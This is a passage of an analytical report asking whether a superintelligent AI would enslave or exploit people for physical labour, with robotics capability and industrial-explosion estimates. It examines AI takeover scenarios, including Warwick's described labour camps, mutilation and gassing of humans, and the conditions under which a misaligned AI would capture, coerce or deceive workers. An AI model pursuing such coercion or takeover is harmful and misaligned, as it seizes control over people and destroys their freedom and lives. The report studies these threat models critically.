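# Would superintelligent machines have reason to enslave or exploit people for physical labour?

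## What is being asked, and who has argued that machines would need human workers?

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most writing on the dangers of such a system is about whether it would kill people or take control of the world from them. A smaller literature, with roots in the nineteenth century, is about whether it would put people to work. Machines have gained on people faster in reasoning than in handling objects (the next section explains why), so there may be a period, the physical gap, in which machines outthink people but still do many physical tasks worse or at higher cost. During that period, a system with large plans and few capable robots would have some use for human labour, and it might take that labour by force.

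Whether a superintelligent machine would have reason to enslave or exploit people for physical labour depends on its incentives. A cruel or kind system might act against those incentives, keeping slaves at a loss or refusing to keep them at a profit. The question is harder for a system that cares about something else entirely and treats people like any other means to its goals.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied much of the vocabulary for thinking about that case. A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake. His deliberately odd examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi and making paperclips. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a final goal. Bostrom argues that how clever a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal might be, a claim he calls the orthogonality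 thesis. If he is right, one cannot infer from a system's intelligence alone whether it would be gentle or tyrannical.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, gives a reason to take the labour question seriously. Some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them even if their final goals differ. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. Even a system that only calculates pi would have a use for more computers, which require power stations and mines, and people or machines would have to do the physical work. In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources".

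So far, this argument gives machines a convergent reason to get physical work done, but not to get it from people, let alone from captives. Bostrom says explicitly that convergence lets an observer predict an agent's intermediate aims, but not the specific actions it would take to achieve them. The aim of better technology also favours replacing human labour. Bostrom describes that aim as a search for more efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs, and a human workforce is a way of turning food into work that a good engineer would try to improve on.

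The idea of a superintelligence that cannot do physical work well is coherent, because superintelligence is defined in terms of cognition. In the 2012 paper Bostrom takes intelligence to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a system could have any amount of that skill without having hands. However, Bostrom also observes that people underrate how much cognition goes into motor control and perception, since both come naturally to them. A system far ahead of people in virtually every cognitive domain might therefore learn to control a body well. Its remaining physical limits would then lie in the bodies themselves, which might be too few, too fragile or too expensive.

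### What counts as slavery

Coerced labour is work that someone obtains by force or threat from people who are not free to leave, and slavery is its most complete form. Exploitation is a broader term for taking unfair advantage of people, which includes slavery but also deceiving them or underpaying them because they are desperate. If an AI system invents a company, advertises in the company's name and has strangers assemble equipment without knowing what it is for, it may well be exploiting them, but they are not slaves, because they can quit. A system that says what it is, pays the going rate and lets people leave is simply an employer. AI could plan and supervise the work in all these cases, so people who take orders from a machine are not necessarily slaves.

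Killing or ignoring people is different from enslaving them. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of dangers and proposed remedies, hold that a powerful system could threaten human existence without being hostile, since indifference to human survival could be enough. They quote a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A slaveholder, by contrast, needs the person alive, fed and able to move. So the argument that a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with what its makers or people in general want) would kill everyone is separate from the argument that it would enslave them. If anything, the first counts against the second, at least for as long as the system has work that only people can do.

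### Warwick's labour camps

The fullest argument that machines would enslave people comes from Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. His book *March of the Machines* appeared in March 1997, and Warwick (1997), *Come in humans, your time is up*, a newspaper article published the next day, summarises the argument. Warwick argues that people dominate other animals because of their intelligence, since plenty of animals are stronger and faster, and that machines will become more intelligent than people. He concedes that an intelligent network that could not physically affect the outside world could do little more than take over the banks, the stock exchange and trade. But such a network might also control missiles and pilotless aircraft. The side with the more intelligent system would then win a war, and a side that switched off its own system would be exposed.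 From there Warwick moves directly to "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets".

The step from military dominance to slavery is a large one, because dominance would show, at most, that machines *could* hold slaves, not that they would have any work for slaves to do.

In Warwick's chapter "In the Year 2050", machines keep many people as general labourers. People can follow orders in a very limited vocabulary, and they fill a physical gap by working "over rough terrain or where we need to climb into irregularly shaped places". The chapter appears in *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998), a slightly revised version of the earlier book. Jim Fehlinger (1999), in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, copied a long extract to the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology.

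The rest of the extract describes how the machines run the workforce. They geld the labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. They house them in camps with little light and just enough heat to keep them alive. Labourers start work at 12 and work almost 16 hours a day. They peak at about 18 and are worn out and incinerated by 27 or 28, though a few strong ones last into their early thirties. Some wild humans survive, mostly underground, and the machines occasionally gas whole regions to clear them out. Warwick's machines thus enslave or exterminate people depending on whether they are useful.

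On Warwick's figures, the arrangement does not obviously benefit the machines. They feed each labourer for 12 years before any work begins and get about 16 years of work in return, and the camps are an additional cost. Human labour could still be cheaper than climbing robots if the robots were very expensive or broke down every week. But the extract does not compare the two, so the reader cannot tell why the machines use people.

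The brain surgery is also strange, because machines that can operate on the brains of an entire workforce can already do very delicate manual work. They might still need people elsewhere, since an operating theatre, unlike a hillside, is level, well lit and the same every day. But their surgical skill suggests that few kinds of job would be left for people. Removing abstract thought would also presumably remove some of the improvisation that makes a person worth sending into an awkward space.

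In April 1998 Warwick introduced a discussion on the subject at the Institute for Social Inventions in London. A write-up that Spudboy100 (2002) reposted is headed "How to stop machines enslaving humans" and warns that advanced machines would probably show people as little consideration as people show lower forms of life. This comparison supports the slavery argument less than it seems to, because although people put horses to work, they eat, poison, build over or never notice most other species.

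### How readers took it

Fehlinger posted the extract about the camps and the incinerator in reply to Yudkowsky (1999), who had approved of Warwick's "high-tech playfulness". They were discussing Salon's *Professor cyborg*, a profile that introduced Warwick by referring to *The Matrix*. The machines in that film keep people as living batteries, using their bodies for energy rather than labour.

Hal Finney (1999), replying a few hours later, granted that the scenario was possible but thought that it "smacks of racism". He pointed out that whenever one group had worked another to death in camps, the villains were human. He saw no reason to expect more villainy from machines as such, and thought it equally likely that sentient machines would be the slaves. His point about prejudice is fair, but it doesn't address the problem of rough terrain. A system could have work to do on a hillside, and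 nothing to send there, without being wicked. His examples also partly support the scenario, because they show that forced labour has appealed to people who had no cheaper source of work.

John Grigg (1999), in *Professor Cyborg.. and the Matrix dilemma rebutted by Donaldson*, passed on a book review by Thomas Donaldson from the magazine *Cryonics*. Donaldson called the book's main argument, that computers will take over the world, "almost laughable". He said the cleverest people seldom rule, citing brilliant Greek slaves who served Roman masters and never rebelled. He argued that engineers could make computers more obedient than any slave and require them to consult people about anything outside their remit. A computer would not attempt a takeover unless it wanted to, he added, and being intelligent would not automatically give it desires.

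Reviewers in the press had already complained that Warwick treated machines as if they were people. In the *New Statesman* in April 1997, John Durant cited a passage in which Warwick describes the chess computer Deep Blue as deliberately letting Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him that it was the better player. Durant could not tell how seriously Warwick meant such passages. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, writing in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, regarded machines as man-made extensions of human organs and judged Warwick's predictions of rebellion "grossly exaggerated". They added that people could send other machines against any that did rebel.

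The charge of anthropomorphism is fair where the scenario depends on machines that enjoy ruling or despise the weak, but the instrumental version needs neither motive. Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's well-known illustration of the error, a pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and did not consider whether the monster would. Warwick may have made the same mistake by having his machines build labour camps because human conquerors did. Donaldson is right that desire does not come with intelligence (the orthogonality thesis states much the same idea more carefully), but the instrumental version requires only a final goal that takes physical work to achieve, as a great many goals do. His better reply is that people could build machines to obey. If that succeeds, there is no misaligned system and the question does not arise,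 but whether it would succeed is a separate dispute.

### The search for reasons to keep people

Others have started from Warwick's premise, that machines would need people for something, and drawn a comforting conclusion from it. While he was preparing the survey with Yampolskiy, Kaj Sotala wanted to cover the claim that AI is no great danger because it will always need something that people have. He had only two sources for it, and he asked the readers of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk, for more. Sotala's *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments* and the replies to it make a fairly complete catalogue:

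- One of the two sources Sotala already had was Samuel Butler, the English novelist, who argued in 1863 that machines would rely on people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring, and would probably treat them kindly for that reason, much as people treat horses and dogs. Butler also considered a time when machines could reproduce without help.
- Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, had told one commenter in an interview that it is very hard to get rid of every dependency in a system as tangled as life. He added that people would serve as a backup, because if all the machines disappeared people would build them again.
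- A superintelligence might preserve people, or run simulations of them, in order to study its own origins and so learn what kinds of alien it might one day meet. A critic replied that people would then have to be a better use of resources than anything else the system could think of, which is a strong claim.
- People might have a creativity or a mathematical insight that machines lack. Sotala's other source, the philosopher J. R. Lucas, had used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. A commenter objected that the argument was broken and that, even if it were sound, it would hardly be a reason to keep people around.
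- Machines might respect their makers, or spare them in the hope that their own more powerful successors would follow the example.
- People more or less maintain themselves, so an AI on its way to somewhere better (the commenter suggested Jupiter) might rely on them until it had established itself there. Another reader objected that a system able to subjugate humanity ought to be able to build robots, a point that belongs with the problem of capture and gets its full treatment there.

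Few of these arguments concern manual work. Butler's does, as does the one about the stopover on the way to Jupiter, and Vinge's dependencies might include some. In the others, people supply information, insight or an object of sentiment. This is partly because Sotala asked for cases in which destroying humanity would lose something essentially irreplaceable. He set aside the economic argument that an AI would gain more from trading with people than from destroying them, because he already had citations for it. Physical labour fits his request poorly because, although valuable during the gap, it is replaceable afterwards.

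The catalogue is also a list of reasons why people might survive, but Warwick shows how little that guarantees. His labourers survive because they are useful, and only until they are 28. One commenter in the thread likewise noted that an AI needing humans is not equivalent to a good outcome, and another asked why an AI that needed people might not kill them anyway. A system that needs people has a reason to keep some of them alive, but that need doesn't determine whether it would pay them, trick them or lock them up.

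A more recent exchange, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, focuses on manual work. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without human labour. Cotra raises the possibility of an intermediate stage in which a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, wearing cameras on their heads and earpieces for instructions, would be enough to sustain a population of AIs. Lee accepts this picture but thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs that need a person are scattered across the economy, in places such as telephone poles, crawl spaces and a particular mine in Chile. He also hopes that people would not put up with it.

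The number of workers needed matters a good deal to the slavery question. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes important for scenarios in which AI takes over. Holding a few hundred prisoners in one compound is very different from controlling ten million who work in mines and on telephone poles around the world. Cotra presents coercion and willing help as two ways of filling the same jobs and does not say which an AI system would prefer.

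### The case rebuilt

Warwick supplies the camps, the LessWrong thread supplies the notion of need, and Cotra supplies a workforce with a definite job to do. To get from these to a reason for slavery, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The system needs physical work that people can do.
2. People are the cheapest way to get that work.
3. Force gets it from them on better terms than pay or persuasion would.
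4. The system can capture people and hold them.

Instrumental convergence gives some support to the idea that superintelligent machines would need physical work done, since so many goals require digging up, moving and building things, but it doesn't support the other conditions.

Whether people would be the cheapest source of labour is more contentious. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, denies that they would be. According to *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, people are useful for many things but the best solution to almost none of them, and those who think otherwise usually start with an outcome they like and then look for reasons why an AI would want it. In chess, a human and an AI together now play worse than the AI alone, and doctors who consult an AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI does alone. This is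 a strong reply to the hope that machines would keep people for their advice, but it is much weaker for manual work. Chess and diagnosis are cognitive tasks, in which a superintelligence is ahead by definition, while the physical gap is by definition a time when people still do some other things better or more cheaply.

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, makes a point about force that Warwick never considers. She disputes the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with humanity than humanity trades with ants. She argues that ants could do a lot of valuable work, such as cleaning pipes and mending cracks, but that people can take almost none of it by force. The most they can do is kill the ants and take their dirt. In her view people fail to trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them, and an AI could communicate with people. This is a good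 argument that services are harder to steal than goods. It is a weaker argument that an AI would pay for them, because an AI that can make people an offer can also threaten them. One of Grace's own examples of a useful message to ants, "go over there and we won't kill you", would be coercion if one person said it to another.

Warwick argued in 1997 that machines could capture people because they would already have the missiles. But machines that could terrify a city with missiles would still need another way to march people up a hillside and notice when a prisoner escaped. Timing is also a problem, because human workers are most useful to a system when it has few capable robots, which is also when it has the fewest guards.

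This report treats the conditions separately because people would fare differently depending on which one failed. If the system had no need of human work, or could get the work done more cheaply by machine, it would have no reason of this kind to keep people at all, and would treat them with indifference or worse. If pay or persuasion served it better than force, it would employ people or deceive them. If it could not hold people by force, it would have to hire them, deceive them or go without their labour. The following sections test the conditions, starting with the size of the physical gap and how long it is likely to last.

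## How far behind are machines in physical work, and how long would the gap last?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and nearly thirty years later robots still struggle to tidy a room. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing, balancing and grasping feel easy because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels difficult because it is recent and people are not very good at it. This explains why machines learned to reason first, but not how long they would take to match people's physical skills.

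Robots also have much less data to learn from. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar point out that office work leaves behind documents, meeting notes and screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Developers often collect it by having a person steer a robot through the same task a hundred times.

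Robot hardware also has to be built. A developer can run millions of copies of a trained AI model, but even a perfect design for a humanoid robot would take years to reach millions of units. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and that robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to do the same.

Some of these obstacles would delay a superintelligence more than others. It might learn to control robot bodies from little data or by practising in simulation, but the bodies would still have to be manufactured in large numbers. The length of the physical gap therefore depends on how long machines take to learn to control bodies well and how long it takes to build enough good ones.

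### The robots that exist

Far more robots work in factories than anywhere else. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% from the year before and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59% of the new robots handle parts or tend other machines, and 16% weld or solder. Such robots have traditionally repeated motions that an engineer programmed in advance, so they can do a much narrower range of work than the same number of people could.

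Humanoid robots are closer to a general substitute for human labour, because they can in principle use the doors, ladders and tools that people use. There are few of them, though the exact number is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 13,000 were shipped in 2025. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three different counts: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The second comes from the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026), which counted more than 38,000 for the first nine months, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026).

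Most of these machines do little that a factory owner would pay a worker to do. In Counterpoint's breakdown, over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and producing the training data that humanoids lack. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 machines. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes a conflicting estimate from the founder of the firm behind the lowest count, who puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. "Commercial" may cover shop assistants and tour guides, but adding Counterpoint's whole category for service and guidance, about 19%, brings the total to only 37%. The lower figure seems more believable, since Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter.

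Price is less of an obstacle than it was. The Chinese firm Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500. AgiBot, the market leader, had revenue of about $294 million in the half-year in which it shipped 9,700 robots, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. That is roughly $30,000 a robot, or less if some of the money came from other products. An employer in a rich country pays more than that for a year of almost anyone's labour, so demand would be high for a $30,000 robot that could do what a labourer does.

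### What the best systems can do

Developers control robot arms in two main ways. One is to train a specialist model on recordings of robots at work, so that it turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The newer way is to give camera images to a general AI model, the kind that also writes software and answers questions, and let it command the arm.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Apple that compared Claude Opus 5.5, a general model from the AI company Anthropic, with two leading specialist models, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. Claude controlled a single arm with a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. Nobody had trained it on the tasks or given it ready-made routines for grasping or pushing. Each system tried twelve tabletop tasks nine times each. The table shows six of the tasks and the totals, and the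 times are averages over Claude's successful attempts.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl | 5/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 | 94 s |
| Pack canned food into a bin | 2/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 | 208 s |
| Put every tool except the hammer in a bin | 3/9 | 2/9 | 9/9 | 403 s |
| Pour blue cubes onto a plate | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 | 235 s |
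| Put an upturned bowl on a plate | 2/9 | 0/9 | 7/9 | 484 s |
| Push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula | 0/9 | 0/9 | 9/9 | 601 s |
| All twelve tasks | 30/108 | 49/108 | 104/108 | 280 s |

The general model did better by reasoning about the task. When the bowl was too wide to grip, it moved the plate against the bin the bowl was resting on and pushed the bowl off the edge. In separate demonstrations, it used a wooden spoon to reach for a distant bottle, and it won a game of chess and then put the pieces away in drawers.

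Other tests suggest that specialist models fail many tasks because they don't understand the job. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials when told which object to move, but in none when it had to work that out, for example by recognising that the thing that controls a cursor is a mouse. A system with a reasoning agent in charge succeeded every time, though with only five trials per task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found a similar weakness in five specialist models, none of which exceeded 30% on any of its common-sense tasks. Their success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object, a problem that Claude solved on Apple's table by moving things aside and looking again. A superintelligence would presumably not have this trouble.

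Improvement has been quick too. On 120 simulated tasks, Bagherieh and colleagues measured a success rate of 35% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 83% with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released about ten months later. They also cite another team that used different software to connect Opus 5.5 to the robot and succeeded only 25% of the time on a subset of those tasks. So existing models may be able to do more physical work than anyone has yet got them to do.

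Better reasoning has not yet solved the problem of slowness. An average success took 280 seconds, with the arm moving for 69 and idle for the other 211 while the model reasoned. A person could do most of these tasks in a few seconds. Bagherieh and colleagues concede that the method is not yet practical, but they expect faster and cheaper models to fix that.

A robot's body also limits what it can do. *π0.7* (2026), a paper on a newer specialist model, describes a shirt-folding test on a two-armed robot. Neither the model nor the people it was compared with had folded shirts with that robot before. The model succeeded 80% of the time, and expert operators steering the same robot by remote control succeeded 80.6% of the time. People folding shirts with their own hands hardly ever fail, so some of the shortfall must come from the robot or the awkwardness of steering it, and a better mind might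 not remove it.

Robots also perform worse outside the laboratory. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 head-to-head comparisons at 124 places, including homes, food courts, parks and factories, between September and late October 2026. The general models were competitive with the specialists, but every system had trouble finishing tasks reliably. The hardest test used the Unitree G1, the $13,500 humanoid. The specialist models were trained on 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks that combined walking with handling objects. None of them completed any of the tasks, and on average they got between 13% and 23% of the way through.

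### Where people are still ahead

People remain clearly better at work that moves from place to place, changes from day to day or depends on touch. All three are true of the work of a plumber replacing a valve behind a boiler, an electrician pulling cable through an old wall or a mechanic feeling for a bolt she cannot see. Such jobs are common in installation, maintenance and repair. Robots also have difficulty with soft and floppy materials, and factories still assemble car wiring largely by hand. People are also much faster at any task a robot has not specifically practised.

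In Warwick's scenario, machines keep human labourers for work on rough terrain and in awkward spaces. The point about awkward spaces has held up better, since four-legged robots now cross rough ground quite well. Machines passed people long ago at lifting heavy loads, welding the same seam all day and placing parts to within a fraction of a millimetre. People's advantage is mostly that they combine moderate strength and dexterity with the ability to get to wherever the problem is.

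A system that had to run an economy would need a lot of this work. One that only had to keep some data centres going would need less, but still some, because data centres also have valves and cables.

### Binder's argument that the robots would follow quickly

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes the best-developed case for a short gap. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he considers an AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, a much lower bar than superintelligence. He argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, so doing all of them would take real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning. A system with those skills could run machinery.

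He does not think the machinery would be hard to supply. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they could not see or think. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. A crude body under competent control can evidently do skilled work. Machines also would not need to imitate people, since a tool can be attached directly to an arm without a hand, and engineers can lay out new factories for robots.

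Apple's results support the first part of this argument, because a model that wasn't built for robotics beat models that were. The examples of crude bodies are weaker evidence. The amputee with the hook still has a shoulder, a back, a sense of balance and usually another hand. Binder himself says that remote manipulators were worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which suggests that they were slow or expensive compared with hands. These examples show that a machine can do the work, but not that it can do it cheaply enough to replace people, and the gap lasts as long as people are cheaper.

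Binder next estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and John von Neumann later worked out how to calculate such an economy's maximum growth rate. In an economy with a single product, if every $100 worth of machines can make new machines at a rate of $69 a year, after covering running costs and wear, and each new machine immediately starts making more, the stock doubles in a year through compounding. Binder did the equivalent calculation for 402 American industries as they were in 2017, with robots and chips in place of the workers.

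He found that output would double roughly every year. Construction delays would lengthen that to well under two years, and if the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result, because they make up so little of the total. Today's economy grows far more slowly because a new factory is no use without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing what has worn out.

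The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder's article gives slower figures for the transition from today's economy, and these are the ones that matter for the physical gap. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during this boom, because idle plants would be worth running again. Demand for human physical labour could therefore peak after machines had surpassed people at mental work.

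Binder also considers tasks that resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone displaced from the other nineteen tasks could do the twentieth. He expects machines to have learned that task by then. This reduces the threat to growth, but it also implies that people could keep doing some physical work for quite a long time without being scarce, which would leave them in a poor position to bargain.

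### Six weeks or five months

Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and does the work of someone who earns $30 an hour. It would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar do a similar calculation and find that a robot would earn back its cost in about five months. They assume that the robot costs $100,000. An American manual labourer earns roughly $40,000 a year. Their robot works day and night, which triples its output, and under AI control it is twice as productive per hour as the average worker, so it earns $240,000 a year.

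The two robots earn almost the same amount, as $30 an hour around the clock comes to about $263,000 a year. Binder assumes a higher wage and an ordinary worker's productivity, while Davidson and Hadshar assume a lower wage and much higher productivity, and these differences nearly cancel out. The results differ mainly because of the price of the robot. At $100,000, Binder's robot would take about four and a half months to pay for itself, and at $30,000 theirs would take six or seven weeks. In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar put the price of a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, and prices since then have supported Binder's assumption.

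Both calculations assume a robot that can replace a person hour for hour, and no such robot is for sale. If a $30,000 robot took ten times as long as a person on each task, as Apple's arm perhaps did, Binder's six weeks would become almost 14 months, not counting the cost of repairs, electricity or computing.

The number of robots could take longer than five months to double, even if each robot pays for itself in that time. Davidson and Hadshar make two corrections to their simple case. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over many years. If the number of robots is to double within a year, their earnings have to cover new factories almost at once. Second, building quickly costs more. A factory normally takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building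 factories in weeks. These corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years. Free cognitive labour from AI would then lower the cost of making robots, perhaps by half, which brings the estimate back to about a year or less.

They check this against American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half of its physical capital. That suggests a doubling in around two years, or one year or less with superhuman management. But they conclude that in the real world the first doublings would probably take "a few years", and they describe the whole note as rough. They credit Binder with suggesting the comparison of capital and output, so the agreement between their estimate and his is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

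Davidson and Hadshar say the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the stock. In the very long run, they think machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats do. If anything like that is possible, the gap would close suddenly.

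### Why it might take longer

Reliability may be the most underrated difficulty. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time, and can't recover from its mistakes, would finish a ten-step job only about two times in three. A failure on Apple's table meant some spilled cubes, but one in a chemical plant could stop production for a day. Robots also break, and until other robots can repair them, every added machine creates some work for people.

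Hands might be another bottleneck. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch, with about 17,000 sensors in the skin of each hand, and that robots are currently trained with little attempt to reproduce it. Manufacturers have begun to work on touch. City News Service reports that a division of AgiBot has launched a hand with touch sensors over its entire surface and has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands in total. It is unclear whether such a hand can find a dropped screw inside a gearbox after a year of daily use. Binder is probably right that factories can be designed to avoid most jobs of this kind, but existing buildings, ships and power lines suit human bodies, and replacing them would take much longer than building robots.

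Supply chains would also slow robot production. Binder acknowledges that the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce. Production is also concentrated in China. Chinese firms shipped over 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to a count quoted by WAM, while Fortune reports that American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. Controlling companies in California would not give a system control of the factories in Shanghai and Hangzhou.

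Governments might also restrict robots. Binder thinks regulation would delay the build-out but not stop it, because any country that allowed it would become far richer, so some country would. This is plausible where AI serves governments and firms that want to be rich. It is less plausible for a system that people have recognised as misaligned. They would have a strong reason to refuse it factories and robots, so it might need human labour for longer.

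### A range

The gap could be very short, or never open, if robotics keeps improving and superintelligence comes late. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030. If superintelligence arrived after a few years of production on that scale, a robot workforce would already exist. If it arrived in the next year or two, there would be some tens of thousands of humanoids, used mostly for entertainment and research, and several million factory arms fixed in place.

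In that case, a reasonable guess is that the gap would last one to ten years, most likely two to five. It could last only a year if the system learned to control robot bodies almost immediately and needed only tens of thousands of them, which manufacturers could supply without new factories. It would probably last two to five years if the system needed tens of millions, since Binder's build-out takes roughly that long. It would last ten years or more only if the hardware stayed unreliable or governments successfully obstructed the work.

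The range depends heavily on how much the system is trying to do. In the exchange about when AI could do without people, Cotra's thousand workers and Lee's tens of millions would imply very different gaps even with identical robots. The range also depends on the kind of work. Factory jobs would probably go first, then construction and mining, and the last people employed for manual work might be repairing old equipment in places that weren't designed with robots in mind.

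## What would human physical labour be worth to a superintelligence during the gap?

Until the gap closed, a superintelligence that needed to build, mine or repair things would have to rely largely on people, because the world has only a few million robots but roughly three and a half billion workers. That alone would make human labour valuable to the system, and its value might increase because people could produce much more under an AI's direction than they do now.

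### The case for ten times today's output

Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought calls the opening stage of the industrial explosion "AI-directed human labour". Robots are still scarce, and AI raises production by telling people what to do. Workers wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, so the AI can watch what each of them is doing and give advice on the spot. It also uses the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and adjusts the plans of large projects as work progresses. None of this requires better robots, so it could start as soon as AI was clever enough, though people would have to adapt and governments would have to allow it. People whose office work had lost its value would move into manual jobs.

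Davidson and Hadshar estimate that all this would raise physical output about tenfold, and they get there by multiplying three gains:

- **Better workers, about 2x.** One study of mostly manual jobs found that a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the average. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times the average. Another study puts the figure at 1.9. AI would bring most people close to that level.
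- **Better-run organisations, about 3x.** Three papers on the productivity of firms imply that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations here because AI without good robots could not quickly replace a firm's poor equipment.
- **More manual workers, about 2x.** They cite no study for this and say only that the switch from mental to manual work "could easily be another 2X".

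The product is twelve, which they round down to ten.

The figure for better workers has the most direct evidence behind it, but it would be hard to reach with advice through an earpiece. The best bricklayer in 700 is so fast partly because of strength, stamina and twenty years of practice, which advice can't supply. The figure for organisations probably involves some double counting, since productive firms tend to have better staff as well as better management. Doubling the manual workforce is plausible in the United States, where a large share of people work at desks, but not worldwide, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers. An AI could move subsistence farmers into factories and farm their land with tractors, but that would make existing manual workers more productive without adding to their number.

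Limited materials and machines would also hold production back. A bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks, and a kiln that already runs day and night can't double its output just because its crew is better organised. In discussion of the note, one of its authors said that the gain would be spread over years. The same author thought that a superintelligence might eventually raise output more than a hundredfold by finding better ways to run companies, which seems very speculative.

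A gain of three to five times is easier to believe than ten, at least in a rich country and within a few years, but even that would make people extremely useful. If we exclude the extra workers, Davidson and Hadshar's estimate implies that each existing worker would produce six times as much. An American labourer who earns $40,000 a year would produce goods worth about $240,000 at today's prices, or $120,000 if the true gain were half as large. Prices would fall as goods became plentiful, but either figure is many times what it costs to keep someone fed, housed and fit to work.

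### How much better are the best workers?

David Manheim, who researches AI risk and policy, objected that assuming a normal distribution of worker quality decides the answer in advance, because the best workers in such a distribution are not far ahead of the average. If the distribution is fat-tailed, a few workers are many times better than average, and bringing everyone up to their level would raise output enormously. Manheim argued that researchers find little variation because they count direct output, such as the number of dishes a cook prepares, rather than outcomes such as profit margins, which vary far more.

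Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and has estimated how fast robot production could grow, replied that studies usually find roughly normal distributions even when they use objective measures. He agreed that the studies may miss some effects, such as what a good worker does for a team's morale. When someone asked Manheim for evidence of fat tails among manual workers, he said he had none and wouldn't expect any to appear in the numbers people collect.

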